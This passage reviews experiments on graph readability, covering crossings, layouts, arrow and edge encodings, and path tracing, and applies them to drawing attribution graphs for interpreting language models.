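*Node-link or Adjacency Matrices* (Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, 2019), the extended version of the 2017 study, provides the broadest comparison of node-link diagrams and matrices, with 864 online participants. One network linked 258 cooking ingredients by 1,090 edges (linear density 4.2), and the other linked 332 US airports by 2,126 edges (linear density 6.4). Each participant used only one type of display and did some of the 14 tasks. Both displays let participants zoom and highlight a node's edges. The table gives the results for most of the tasks.

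| Question | Display with better results |
|---|---|
| Which of two nodes has more edges? | Node-link |
| Does an edge join these two nodes? | Node-link |
| Which of two pairs of nodes is closer together? | Node-link |
| How long is the shortest path? | Node-link |
| How many nodes are within two hops? | Node-link |
| What were your earlier answers? (from memory) | Node-link |
| Which neighbours do two nodes share? | Matrix |
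| Which of two clusters is more interconnected? | Matrix |
| How many clusters are there? | Matrix |
| Are two nodes in the same cluster? | Matrix (faster) |
| Which of two groups has more nodes? | No clear difference |

Finding shared neighbours is one task that is easier in a matrix than in a node-link diagram. The reader compares two rows and looks for columns marked in both, instead of following every line from both nodes. In a circuit graph, the shared neighbours are the features that two causes both act on.

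The node-link result for shortest paths is consistent with the limits from 2020, even though both networks were well beyond them, because Okoe and colleagues gave partial credit. Someone who answered four when the shortest path had three hops scored 0.67, while the 2020 experiment would have counted that answer as wrong. Highlighting also helped participants. The result shows that people did better with node-link diagrams than with matrices, but not that they did well. One participant wrote that the path task seemed "almost impossible when it's more than 2 or 3 connections". Many people using the matrix for the first network gave up on this task.

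Comparisons that use graphs more like causal diagrams have smaller graphs or simpler tasks. *Matrices or node link diagrams* (Keller, Eckert and Clarkson, 2006) used directed graphs with real meanings, taken from engineering products. Its results agreed with earlier comparisons, but its largest network had only 50 nodes. *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations* (Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people judged the overall structure of networks with 500 nodes, but tested detailed reading on networks with 20 and 50. It found matrices the most reliable across the different tasks.

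Some designs try to combine the strengths of matrices and node-link diagrams. *MatLink* draws curved links along the borders of a matrix and gives feedback about connections as the pointer moves. In an experiment on social networks, it significantly outperformed the conventional displays on most tasks, particularly those involving paths.

### Applying the limits to neural circuit graphs

The largest graph in the 2020 experiment had 175 nodes and 1,050 edges, or six edges per node. The typical pruned image graph of Mazur and colleagues has 310 nodes and 53 edges per node. The experiment did not test drawings that dense. But people were already close to chance at six edges per node, so they probably could not reliably find paths in a static drawing with 53.

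The comparison is less certain for smaller circuit graphs because the task and the drawings differed in ways that could help or hinder a reader. The edges in the 2020 study had no direction. Arrows let a reader ignore half the possible moves at each node, but they also take up space, and people have to read them correctly. The participants also had to find only one shortest path. A total causal effect is harder to find on the same graph because it depends on every path.

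The nodes had no labels either. With labels, someone looking for a route from "Dallas" to "Austin" can guess that it goes through "Texas" and look there first. That saves time if the guess is right, though it may lead the reader to overlook a shortcut.

All the drawings came from one force-directed layout program, and all the graphs were generated the same way. Attribution graphs have a natural order, from the words of the prompt through the layers of the model to the output, and a drawing that follows this order gives the reader a direction to search in. Circuit researchers also use interactive displays and may spend hours on one graph, while participants in the 2020 study had under two hours for 42 graphs. Finding a named feature and seeing that a graph has two main routes are also different tasks from the one in the study, and they may remain possible at much larger sizes.

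A simplified diagram with 20 supernodes and 40 arrows has fewer nodes than any graph in the experiment and only two edges per node, so its size alone should not prevent people from following it. The pruned graph it was made from will often be far outside the range in which people could reliably find even one path.

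## Edge crossings, bends, symmetry and other layout properties

One layout program produced all the drawings in the 2020 experiment. Another program might have arranged the same graphs with fewer edge crossings, and people might then have coped with larger graphs. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested which layout properties, which they call "aesthetics", make graphs easier to read.

### How to measure a layout

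*Metrics for Graph Drawing Aesthetics* (Purchase, 2002) defined scores from 0 to 1 for most of the properties in the table. Other researchers added crossing angle and stress.

| Property | What it measures | Supposed ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Edge crossings | Points where two edges intersect | None |
| Bends | Corners in an edge between its two nodes | None |
| Symmetry | How much of the drawing mirrors itself about some axis | As much as possible |
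| Minimum angle | The smallest angle between edges at the same node | Edges spread evenly around each node |
| Orthogonality | How closely nodes and edges follow a square grid | Everything on the grid |
| Consistent flow | How far directed edges point the same way | All in one direction |
| Crossing angle | The angle at which two edges cross | 90 degrees |
| Stress | The mismatch between distance on the page and distance in hops | None |

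The score for crossings is 1 − *c*/*c*max, where *c* is the number of crossings and *c*max is the number of pairs of edges that don't share a node. Pairs that share a node are left out because two straight edges that meet at a node can't cross. A square with both diagonals has three pairs that don't share a node. The diagonals cross once, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. This is also the worst score the graph can get, because no straight-line drawing of it has more than one crossing. So a poor drawing can get a high score, and a score of 0.8 for crossings is not comparable with 0.8 for bends.

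Symmetry is much harder to compute. Purchase's method considers a possible mirror axis midway between every pair of nodes, tolerates small misalignments, and gives more weight to symmetric parts that cover a larger area. Its worst-case running time grows with the seventh power of the number of nodes, so doubling the number of nodes could multiply the running time by 128.

### Purchase's experiments

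Purchase, Cohen and James (1995), in *Validating Graph Drawing Aesthetics*, gave 49 second-year computer science students printed booklets with nine drawings of one graph, which had 16 nodes and 28 edges. Three drawings differed in the number of crossings (6, 24 or 42), three in the number of bends (6, 18 or 30) and three in symmetry. The students had 45 seconds per drawing to answer three questions about a pair of nodes: the length of the shortest path between them, the minimum number of nodes whose removal would disconnect them, and the minimum number of edges whose removal would do so. A week later, 35 of the students did the same with a sparser graph of 18 edges.

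In both graphs, errors rose significantly with crossings and with bends. Symmetry had no detectable effect, but this result is inconclusive. The drawings that varied in symmetry had no crossings or bends, and most students answered every question about them correctly, so more symmetry could hardly have reduced errors.

In *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?* (1997), Purchase then compared five properties on screen with 55 students, again using drawings with 16 nodes and 28 edges. For each property, one drawing was meant to be easy to read and one hard, while the other four properties stayed within a moderate range. The table gives the average number of errors on the three questions and the average total time in seconds.

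| Property | Errors: easy | Errors: hard | Time: easy | Time: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 0.29 | 0.80 | 66 | 140 |
| Bends | 0.24 | 0.53 | 67 | 81 |
| Symmetry | 0.29 | 0.31 | 56 | 68 |
| Minimum angle | 0.36 | 0.38 | 77 | 68 |
| Orthogonality | 0.36 | 0.36 | 71 | 77 |

Crossings had by far the largest effect. They more than doubled the time, and the heavily crossed drawing was significantly worse than each of the other four hard drawings in both time and errors. Bends significantly increased errors but not time, and symmetry reduced time without affecting errors. The other two properties had no significant effect.

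This ranking depends on how bad each hard drawing was. The experiment used only one heavily crossed drawing and one heavily bent one, and they may not have been equally extreme. The crossing scores ranged only from 0.88 to 1 and the bend scores from 0.47 to 0.96, but the two scales are not comparable. The experiment is still good evidence that many crossings make a small graph harder to read, but it is weaker evidence that a designer should always accept an extra bend to avoid a crossing.

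Purchase also warned that the results concerned questions about structure, and that people using software design diagrams for their normal purpose might be affected differently. The poster *Which picture do you prefer?* describes an experiment on preference, in which 79 people each made ten choices between two drawings of the same graph. They chose the drawing with fewer crossings 65% of the time and the one with less stress 57% of the time. Crossings clearly affected preference, but participants didn't have to answer questions using the drawings they chose, so the experiment didn't test whether those drawings were easier to read.

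### The angle at which edges cross

Eye tracking suggests that edge crossings at small angles do much more harm than those near 90 degrees. In *An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout* (Huang, 2008), 16 people searched for paths in drawings with different crossing angles. Their eyes slowed down and moved back and forth around small-angle crossings, but passed over those near 90 degrees as if nothing were there. Crossings made little difference when people only had to locate a node.

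One possible reason is that neurons in the visual system respond most strongly to lines of particular orientations. Two lines that cross at a small angle have similar orientations, so the eye can easily leave one and continue along the other.

Huang, Eades and Hong (2014), in *Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read*, tested how crossing angle affects readability in two experiments. In the first, a controlled experiment, 22 people determined the length of a path crossed by parallel edges, and did better when the crossing angle was larger. In the second, 37 people looked for shortest paths in drawings of real-world graphs with a mix of large and small angles, and small angles were again associated with worse performance. Of four ways to summarise the angles in a drawing, the smallest crossing angle on the path best predicted performance. This suggests that one bad crossing on a path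 can matter more than a good average across the drawing.

Huang and Huang compared the effects of the number of edge crossings and the angle at which edges cross. Together, these explained 33% of the variation in time, accuracy, mental effort and overall efficiency. The angle accounted for about 38% of that share, which suggests that the number of crossings matters somewhat more. This doesn't conflict with Purchase's null result for minimum angle, because that result concerned the angle between edges leaving the same node.

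### Do crossings matter in large graphs?

Most of this evidence comes from graphs with at most a few dozen nodes. In *Are Crossings Important for Drawing Large Graphs?*, Kobourov, Pupyrev and Saket (2014) compared graphs of 40 and 120 nodes, taken from data on recipe ingredients and research co-authorship. They ran ordinary layout programs 10,000 times on each graph, then kept the drawing with the fewest crossings and one with about twice as many. Sixteen participants had to find the length of a shortest path, the node with the most edges, all the neighbours of one node and the shared neighbours of two.

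Kobourov and colleagues concluded that extra crossings significantly harmed performance on small graphs but not on large ones. The results look different when separated by linear density (edges per node). The times in the table are for correct answers only.

| Graph | Accuracy: fewer crossings | Accuracy: more crossings | Seconds: fewer crossings | Seconds: more crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nodes, 60 edges | 93.7% | 92.9% | 44.2 | 51.3 |
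| 40 nodes, 100 edges | 94.5% | 85.9% | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| 120 nodes, 180 edges | 89.1% | 89.0% | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| 120 nodes, 300 edges | 83.5% | 77.3% | 62.5 | 64.7 |

Accuracy fell significantly in the denser graphs of both sizes and hardly changed in the sparser ones. For all small graphs together, it fell significantly, from 94.1% to 89.4%. For all large graphs, the fall was only slightly smaller, from 86.3% to 83.1%, but not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). With 16 participants, this difference in significance doesn't show that the effect depends on graph size. The evidence on time is also unclear, because the published test statistic for large graphs implies a *p*-value of about 0.06, but the reported value is 0.24.

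The average for large graphs also combines opposite effects. More crossings made people slower and less accurate at finding shortest paths, but more accurate at finding shared neighbours. Kobourov and colleagues suggest that people may have been more attentive when the drawing looked difficult. The study therefore gives little reason to ignore crossings when the task is to trace paths in a large graph.

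An ordinary layout program may reduce edge crossings somewhat with no extra work, which is a reason not to spend much effort on removing them. Many programs reduce stress instead, which is the mismatch between the distances separating nodes on the page and the number of hops between them. Kobourov and colleagues laid out nine graphs 1,000 times each with two programs, only one of which works by reducing stress. With both programs, drawings with less stress usually had fewer crossings too, with correlations ranging from 0.22 to 0.91.

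### Why the findings differ

Differences in task explain much of the disagreement. Someone following a line has to get through each crossing on it, but someone looking for a label does not. On easy graphs, only crossings on the path may matter, as Ware and colleagues found. The results also depend on how many crossings the drawings had to begin with. Purchase compared few or no crossings with many, while Kobourov and colleagues compared many with about twice as many. Even the better drawing of their graph with 40 nodes and 100 edges had 139 crossings.

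Sometimes a drawing with more crossings is easier to use. *Bridging Network Science and Vision Science* (Bae, Cave and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment by Dwyer and colleagues in which people looked for cliques, groups of nodes that all have edges to one another. People took about 8 seconds and were right 97% of the time with a force-directed layout that had 13 crossings, compared with about 27 seconds and 80% with a grid-like layout that had 7.

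Bae and colleagues explain such results by asking what the visual system has to do. They identify five processes:

- Attention selects part of the drawing, such as one node and its edges.
- Visual search finds a target among similar-looking objects.
- Perceptual organization groups objects that are close together, aligned or similar in colour.
- Ensemble coding gives a quick impression of a whole set, such as where the edges are densest.
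- Object recognition matches a shape to one the reader already knows.

On this account, the force-directed layout pulls each clique into a compact tangle that people recognise as an object, and the crossings inside the tangle help it stand out. This is plausible, but the two layouts differed in more than crossings, and Bae and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis to test in new experiments. Their framework also covers only fairly small, sparse graphs, with 21 to 50 nodes, at most two edges per node and no edge strengths.

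The same processes can mislead readers. In a dense area, ensemble coding may make everything seem connected, because the reader sees a dark patch instead of separate edges. A reader of a circuit graph might correctly see that two groups of features are heavily connected but be wrong about whether a particular feature in one group affects a particular feature in the other.

### Why layout cannot rescue a dense graph

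However good the layout program, a dense graph must have many crossings. By a theorem known as the crossing lemma, any drawing on a flat page of a graph with *n* nodes and *e* edges, with at most one edge between any two nodes and *e* at least 4*n*, has at least

*e*³ / (64*n*²)

crossings. Curving the edges doesn't help. The proof takes three steps:

1. A graph without crossings can have at most 3*n* − 6 edges. Removing one edge at each crossing leaves such a graph, so a drawing must have at least *e* − 3*n* crossings.
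2. Take the drawing with the fewest crossings, *c*, and keep each node with probability *p*. An edge survives only if both its ends do, and a crossing only if all four ends do. On average, this leaves *pn* nodes, *p*²*e* edges and *p*⁴*c* crossings.
3. The bound from the first step also applies to what remains, so *p*⁴*c* ≥ *p*²*e* − 3*pn*. Choosing *p* = 4*n*/*e* gives the formula.

With the number of nodes fixed, doubling the edges multiplies the minimum by eight. The last column of the table is twice the number of crossings divided by the number of edges, since each crossing involves two edges.

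| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Minimum crossings | Average per edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A size at which most answers failed in 2020 | 50 | 300 | 169 | 1.1 |
| Illustrative dense graph | 300 | 20,000 | 1.39 million | 139 |
| Typical pruned image graph of Mazur and colleagues | 310 | 16,297 | 704,000 | 86 |

In the pruned image graph, a path of three average edges would meet about 260 crossings even in the best possible drawing. The formula behind this figure gives only a lower limit, so real drawings have more crossings. The formula doesn't apply to the recipe graph with 40 nodes and 100 edges, but the best of 10,000 layouts of that graph still had 139 crossings.

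Layout can improve a small, sparse diagram far more than it can improve the pruned graph. A graph of 20 nodes can have at most 54 edges without any crossings, and a diagram of 20 supernodes and 40 arrows is well below that limit. For the pruned graph, the only ways to avoid the tangle are to remove edges, show fewer at a time or use something other than lines.

### Layered drawing

Causal graphs have a direction, and a layered drawing uses it to arrange the nodes so that all or nearly all arrows point the same way. If the graph has cycles, the program first reverses a few edges temporarily. The rest of the method has three steps, shown here for the simplified Dallas graph:

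1. Assign layers. Each node goes in a later layer than all its causes. "Dallas" and "capital" are in the first layer, "Texas" and "say a capital" in the second, "say Austin" in the third and the output in the fourth. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" skips a layer, so the program puts an invisible placeholder for it in the second.
2. Order the nodes in each layer. A common method sorts them by the average position of their neighbours in the layer before, then sweeps back and forth through the layers to improve the result. Suppose that the first layer is "Dallas", "capital" and the second is "say a capital", "Texas", placeholder. The edge from "capital" then crosses both edges from "Dallas". Moving "say a capital" to the end removes both crossings.
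3. Place the nodes. The program keeps the order but adjusts the spacing, so that long edges are as straight as possible, and then replaces each placeholder with a piece of line.

Finding the order with the fewest crossings is computationally hard, even for two layers, so programs generally settle for a good one.

A detailed attribution graph usually places token positions along the horizontal axis and model layers along the vertical axis, which fixes most of these choices. A feature at the third token in layer 10 has to go in that column and row, so the program can rearrange only the features that share a cell and can't move one to another column to avoid a crossing.

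In return, a node's column shows which word it belongs to. Someone looking for the Dallas features can start in the column above that word, and edges never run from a later word back to an earlier one. Readers of node-link diagrams generally have little to guide their search, but Bae and colleagues mention layered layouts as an exception. Merging copies of a feature from several positions, as Mazur and colleagues do, removes this advantage because the merged node no longer belongs to one column.

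The extra crossings may slow even readers who don't have to follow them. *Establishing Aesthetics based on Human Graph Reading Behavior* (Huang, 2011) describes an experiment by Körner and Albert in which crossings in hierarchical drawings affected response time more than line slopes or the number of levels did. People were slower even when the lines they needed crossed nothing, apparently because the whole drawing looked disordered. A fixed grid therefore seems best for finding features and seeing roughly where information flows, while a small circuit that has already been selected may be easier to trace in a freer layered drawing.

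## Showing direction, sign and strength on edges

Readers of a causal graph need to know which end of each line is the cause, how large the effect is, and whether it is positive or negative. Several experiments have tested ways to show direction. There is less evidence on how to show strength and sign, and a design that works for one property can make another harder to read.

### Arrowheads and their alternatives

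The usual way to show direction is an arrowhead where the line meets its target. Holten and van Wijk (2009), in *A user study on visualizing directed edges in graphs*, compared arrowheads with five other designs:

- a tapered line, wide at the source and narrow at the target
- a clockwise curve
- a line that changes from green to red
- a line that changes from light to dark
- a line that changes from dark to light.

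Participants judged whether one node had a directed connection to another in randomly generated graphs. Tapered lines clearly outperformed the other five designs. Combining designs, such as tapering a curved line, brought no significant further gain. Arrowheads did badly mainly because they overlap. *An Extended Evaluation of the Readability of Tapered, Animated, and Textured Directed-Edge Representations* (Holten, Isenberg and colleagues, 2011) calls them a poor choice for all but very simple graphs.

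Two follow-up experiments added animation, in which dashes move along the line towards the target. In *Performance Evaluation of Tapered, Curved, and Animated Directed-Edge Representations in Node-Link Graphs*, Holten, Isenberg and colleagues (2010) used graphs of 60 to 135 nodes. Tapered and animated lines both did significantly better than lines that curved most sharply near the source. The only significant difference between tapered and animated lines was that people read tapered lines of medium length faster.

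In the 2011 experiment, 25 people answered 300 questions each about graphs of 70, 140 or 280 nodes. The question was always whether they could get from a green node to an orange node in exactly one step. The designs were tapered lines, animated dashes and rows of grey chevrons (">>>"), plus versions of the dashes and chevrons that stretched on long edges. If *L* is the length of an edge and *L*avg the average length, the pattern stretched by a factor of

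0.5 + 0.5 × *L*/*L*avg.

On an edge twice as long as average, the pattern was therefore 1.5 times its normal length. A reader could estimate from any part of the line how far away its end was. A taper gives a similar clue, because its width at any point depends on how much of the line remains.

Average times ranged only from 1.32 to 1.57 seconds, and accuracy from 93.2% to 97.4%. Tapered lines were the fastest, but the difference was significant only against plain chevrons. Stretched animation was significantly more accurate than tapering, and people using it were hardly slower on larger graphs. Chevrons did worst. Holten and colleagues concluded that stretching improved the animated lines, but the gain in accuracy was significant only for short edges. On long edges, plain animation was more accurate on average than stretched animation.

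These accuracy figures look better than they are. The correct answer was "yes" in only about a quarter of the trials, so someone who always answered "no" would have been right about 75% of the time. The graphs were also sparse. Each node had only one or two outgoing edges, so linear density (edges per node) was at most 2, whereas the typical pruned image graph of Mazur and colleagues has 53 edges per node. The "dense" graphs differed mainly in having more nodes. Participants also never had to follow a path of more than one hop.

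Designers who want to keep arrowheads can use the algorithms in *Placing Arrows in Directed Graph Layouts* (2022), which position each arrowhead to overlap as little as possible with other arrowheads and lines. A layered drawing, such as a detailed attribution graph, may not need arrowheads, because the vertical axis shows the direction of every edge.

### What readers take an arrow to mean

A reader may see which way an arrow points and still misunderstand what it stands for. In *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams* (Heiser and Tversky, 2006), 67 students each wrote a description of a diagram of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system. Half the diagrams had arrows showing the order of operations. The researchers counted statements about structure, such as where a part is, and about function, such as what a part does.

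| Diagram | Statements about structure | Statements about function |
|---|---|---|
| Without arrows | 1.65 | 1.26 |
| With arrows | 0.52 | 2.24 |

In a second experiment, other students read a description and sketched the system. Of the 93 who read about its function, 62 drew arrows to show how it operates, compared with 16 of the 103 who read about its structure. Arrows therefore strongly suggest that a diagram shows how something works. But the experiments didn't test whether readers could tell one kind of arrow from another. Heiser and Tversky list many possible meanings for arrows, including connection, sequence, change over time, movement and force. They tried to separate statements about motion from statements about causes, but the distinction wasn't useful because people mixed the two.

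Textbooks are no more consistent. In *Arrows in Biology*, Wright, Cardenas and colleagues (2018) found arrows in 632 of the 1,214 figures (52%) in an introductory biology textbook. The arrows had many meanings, and the researchers found no correlation between an arrow's style and its meaning. Few styles had an intrinsic meaning for the people in their study, and illustrators did not always use those few as students expected. According to UW–Madison's *New study identifies problems with diagrams commonly used by chemistry teachers*, undergraduates often misread the arrows in chemistry diagrams, while their instructors often assume that the diagrams need no explanation.

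Readers can also misunderstand a diagram by taking every arrow as a cause. *Disambiguating "Mechanisms" in Pharmacy* discusses a common diagram of how the thyroid gland makes and activates its hormones, in which some arrows show one thing producing another, while others show time, transfer or a modifying influence.

In the Dallas graph, the arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" means that the Texas features contributed directly to the "say Austin" features on this prompt, with attention held fixed. A reader might make similar mistakes about this arrow, thinking that it shows the order in which the model considers two ideas, or a general association between them. A legend can explain the correct meaning in one sentence, but changing the arrow's style probably can't.

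### Strength

Strength is a quantity, and people compare quantities more accurately in some visual forms than in others. *Graphical Perception* (1984), by the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill, ranks position along a shared scale as the form people judge best, followed by length, then area, with shading and colour saturation last. Part of this ranking was theory, because their experiments compared position only with length and with angle.

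An edge can't easily show strength by position or length, the best two of these forms, because the layout determines both. Designers usually use width or lightness instead. Widths are hard to compare because they are very short lengths, and the lines a reader wants to compare are often far apart and at different angles.

Width also has a small range. If width is proportional to strength and the strongest edge is 5 pixels wide, an edge with a tenth of that strength is half a pixel wide, and one with a hundredth is practically invisible. Making width proportional to the square root of strength widens the edge with a tenth of the strength to about 1.6 pixels. But a line twice as wide then means four times the strength, which readers will not guess without a legend, and they can no longer add up the widths of several inputs.

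Using lightness to show strength lets weak edges fade into the background, but overlapping lines look darker. Holten and colleagues drew their tapered lines at 35% opacity. Where two of these lines overlap, they look like one line at about 58%, so a bundle of weak edges can look like a strong one. People also judge a shade partly by what surrounds it. If widths and shades have a limit like the one Miller reported for tones, a few clearly different levels are more realistic than a continuous scale.

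The experiments on direction used edges without strengths, so they cannot show how well people read direction and strength together. *Visualizing Dynamic Weighted Digraphs with Partial Links* proposes showing weight with colour and direction with tapering. Its case study illustrates the design with migration data but doesn't measure how accurately people read the weights.

### Sign

Sign is easier to show than strength because it has only two values, but misreading it reverses the meaning of the edge. *Circuit Tracing* includes a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays. Features related to basketball have positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football". A reader who took every arrow to mean "promotes" would conclude that the basketball features make the model more likely to answer "football".

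There are three common ways to show sign:

- Colour is visible along the whole line, so the reader doesn't have to find the end. It is hard to see on very thin lines, and black-and-white printing removes it.
- Line style, usually solid for positive and dashed for negative, survives printing. But a short edge may have room for only one or two dashes, and many readers know dashed lines as a symbol for something uncertain or indirect.
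- End symbols show sign and direction together. The usual pair, which biologists also use, is an arrowhead for activation and a blunt bar for inhibition. They don't depend on colour, but they crowd around the target node just as ordinary arrowheads do.

Red and green are a poor choice of colours because about 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent have a red-green colour-vision deficiency, and many of them would find the two kinds of edge hard to tell apart. Green and purple are usually safer, because they also differ in how much blue they contain. Using both colour and an end symbol helps readers who can't make out one of them, and a diagram of 20 supernodes usually has room for both.

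None of the experiments by Holten and his colleagues included negative edges. Their results suggest that end symbols will be hard to read in a crowded graph, because they would overlap as the arrowheads did. The results don't show which design best helps people combine positive and negative effects, which a reader has to do to predict what an intervention will do.

### Fitting all three on one line

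Many combinations fail because they use the same visual feature of the line to show two properties. A tapered edge uses width to show direction, so it can't easily use width to show strength as well. Holten and colleagues warn that tapering may become less effective, or impossible to use, if a designer also has to vary thickness or transparency. Animated lines leave thickness and transparency free but need a screen, and their moving dashes would conflict with a dashed style for negative edges.

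*A taxonomy of visualization tasks for the analysis of biological pathway data* suggests that tapering is worth investigating for diagrams with many types of edge, but says it would need a separate test there because the experiments used simple directed graphs.

In an attribution graph, using position for direction, width for strength and colour for sign creates the fewest conflicts. *Circuit Tracing* follows parts of this scheme. Its simplified diagram for the acronym prompt has the prompt at the bottom and the output at the top, with arrows for direct effects between groups of features. A separate chart of the connections between features uses green bars for positive connections and purple bars for negative ones. Bar charts also show strength well because readers can compare the bars along a shared scale, but they omit the graph's overall structure, so they work best as a supplement for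 one node at a time.

Supernodes make sign harder to show because one arrow stands for many edges. If one feature in a supernode adds 3 to a target and another subtracts 3, the total is zero, and an arrow for the total would disappear even though both features matter. Ameisen and colleagues therefore generally try to group features whose effects on later nodes have the same sign.

### A node with three inputs

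Suppose a feature receives inputs of +5.0, −4.0 and +0.5, and becomes active if the total exceeds 1.2. The total is 1.5, so the feature is active, but only just. The table shows what a reader would conclude from each of three drawings of this node if they knew the exact values of the edges shown.

| Edges in the drawing | Apparent total | Expected total without the +5.0 input | Expected total without the +0.5 input |
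|---|---|---|---|
| Positive edges only | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Largest edge only | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| All three | 1.5 | −3.5 | 1.0 |

Without the negative edge, the feature seems to be far above its threshold. The reader would correctly predict that removing the +5.0 input switches it off, but for the wrong reason, and would not know that removing the −4.0 input would raise the total from 1.5 to 5.5. A test that removed only the largest input would not reveal the mistake.

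The drawing with only the largest edge leads to a similar overestimate and hides the +0.5 input. Although that input is only a tenth of the size of the largest, removing it lowers the total to 1.0 and switches the feature off. A small input may decide the outcome when large inputs nearly cancel, and whole paths through a graph can also nearly cancel. If pruning removes the edges that oppose the main effect, it can cause the same errors before anyone chooses colours or line widths.

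Another drawing could include all three edges, with green for positive, purple for negative and one pixel of width per unit of strength. The reader would see a green line 5 pixels wide, a purple line 4 pixels wide and a very thin green line. This would immediately show that two large effects oppose each other and that the positive one is somewhat larger, which neither of the other drawings shows.

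The exact total is much harder to judge. If the reader misjudges each thick line by 10%, the estimate could be as low as 4.5 − 4.4 + 0.5 = 0.6 or as high as 5.5 − 3.6 + 0.5 = 2.4. The low estimate is below the feature's threshold and the high one is well above it, so the reader can't tell from width and colour alone whether the feature is active. Printing the three values next to the lines would let the reader work this out.

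## Following a path through several edges

To see how "Dallas" leads to "Austin", a reader has to follow one edge after another. The reader must stay on the right line between nodes and choose which line to take next at each node. Psychologists have studied how people follow a line using plain curves, and graph-drawing researchers have studied both tasks together.

### How people trace a line

In a 1986 experiment by Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay, people saw two curves that never crossed and two X marks, and had to decide quickly whether both marks were on the same curve. One mark was always at the centre and the other at a fixed straight-line distance from it, but the route along the curve could be short or long. People took more time to answer "same" when the route was longer, which suggests that they had to trace the curve to find the answer.

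People could trace a line without moving their eyes. The time they took rose with distance along the line at the same rate even when the display was visible for only a quarter of a second. Psychologists disagree about how attention follows the line. Crundall, Dewhurst and Underwood, in *Does attention move or spread during mental curve tracing?*, describe one theory in which attention moves along the line like a zoom lens, and another in which it spreads along the line.

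People trace a line more slowly when other lines are nearby. *Size invariance in curve tracing* (Jolicoeur and Ingleton, 1991) describes an experiment in which people judged whether two dots were on the same line in a field of parallel lines. Increasing the distance between the dots slowed people more when the lines were closer together. The proposed explanation is that people trace through a window of attention that should contain only one line. In open space, the window can be wide and move in large steps. When other lines are close, it must be narrow and needs more steps to cover the same distance.

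Jolicoeur and Ingleton tested this idea on 32 students by doubling the size of the display. The curves became twice as long but also twice as far apart, and tracing time hardly changed. If this applies to graphs, enlarging a drawing won't make its lines much faster to trace once they are clearly visible, but removing neighbouring lines should. The displays had only two curves, though, so applying the result to drawings with thousands of edges is a guess.

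Huang's 2008 eye-tracking experiment used three drawings of a 32-node graph. The path to follow stayed the same and in the same position, and only the rest of the graph moved. The median time to follow the path was 6.8 seconds with no crossings, 14.7 seconds with crossings near 90 degrees, and 29.4 seconds with crossings at small angles. All 16 participants answered correctly every time. Some said that the crossings near 90 degrees had not affected them, although these crossings more than doubled the median time.

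### What makes one path harder than another

Ware, Purchase and colleagues, in *Cognitive measurements of graph aesthetics* (2002), separated the costs of several properties of a path. Purchase's earlier experiments had used drawings made to be good or bad in one respect. Ware and colleagues instead had people find shortest paths in a set of computer-generated drawings, measured the properties of each path, and used regression to estimate how much each contributed to the response time. In simplified form, the model is

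time = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × hops + *b*₂ × turning + *b*₃ × crossings + *b*₄ × branches.

Turning is how sharply the path changes direction at its nodes, so a path with little turning has good continuity. Branches are the other edges at those nodes. Each coefficient estimates the extra time for one more hop, crossing, branch or degree of turning when the other properties stay the same. This works only if the properties vary somewhat independently. Paths with more hops usually have more crossings and branches too, so the regression relies on paths that don't follow this pattern to separate the effects.

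Hops and continuity had the largest effects, but crossings on the path also mattered. Branches made a path harder to follow too, presumably because each one is another line the reader might take.

Continuity matters for layout programs because removing crossings often bends paths. Allowing one crossing may be better than making an important path zigzag to avoid it. But the evidence for the effect of continuity is a statistical association, so some other property of winding paths could explain part of it.

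### Which edges people follow first

At a branch, people tend to first try edges that head towards the target, a habit that Huang calls the geodesic-path tendency. In his first eye-tracking study, he compared five pairs of drawings. One drawing in each pair had crossings on the shortest path and the other did not. The largest graph had 11 nodes and 15 edges. Only one of the drawings with crossings took the 12 participants significantly longer. Most of the delay came from edges that headed towards the target but were not part of the shortest path, because people tried these first and then had to go back.

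His 2008 experiment tested this with a graph of 20 nodes and 32 edges. In one drawing, the shortest path had three hops but curved away from the straight line between its ends, while a four-hop route ran closer to that line. Fifteen of the 16 participants searched the four-hop route first, and three gave a wrong answer. Direction can't explain all the errors, because in another drawing the shortest path ran near the straight line and five people still got it wrong. They spent most of their time in a more tangled part of the drawing, and several participants said that long edges were hard to follow or confirm.

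*Reading Strategies for Graph Visualizations that Wrap Around in Torus Topology* (2023) points out that Huang's analysis relied mainly on videos of eye movements. But Huang and Eades also ran two controlled experiments in *A graph reading behavior* (2009). In the first, people were more likely to start with links towards the target. In the second, they performed significantly better when the branches along the path led away from the target, which made the wrong turns less tempting.

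This habit is sensible when any short path will do. It is riskier in a causal graph, where the reader needs every route that matters. Someone who stops after the first plausible route will tend to miss those that start in another direction. In an attribution graph layered from bottom to top, every edge leads upwards towards the output, so direction rules out fewer wrong turns. Readers probably depend more on labels and edge strength.

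Before people can follow a path, they have to find its ends. Huang describes a study by Körner in which people used eight hierarchical drawings of the same preferences to answer questions such as "Is a better than b?" Their eye movements suggested three stages, two for finding the nodes and a separate one for reasoning about how they were related. A later study by Körner supported this model, and he suggested that doing the stages in sequence reduces the load on the reader.

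Most path experiments highlight both ends of the path, so participants don't have to search for them. In Huang's 2008 experiment, removing the highlighting added between 1.5 and 4.2 seconds to the median times for the three drawings with the same path. Finding one feature among several hundred long labels will probably take much longer, but a search box can save most of that time.

### The right path or the whole drawing

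In the 2020 experiment on larger graphs, properties of the whole drawing predicted difficulty better than properties of the shortest path, probably because people spent more of their time on wrong paths. A simple calculation shows how time spent on wrong paths could reverse the result of Ware and colleagues.

Suppose each hop takes one second and the right path has four hops. The reader also follows two hops on wrong paths in a small graph and 40 in a large one. The table shows what happens if hops in one part of the drawing take twice as long.

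| | Small graph | Large graph |
|---|---|---|
| Normal time | 6 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Right path twice as slow | 10 seconds (+67%) | 48 seconds (+9%) |
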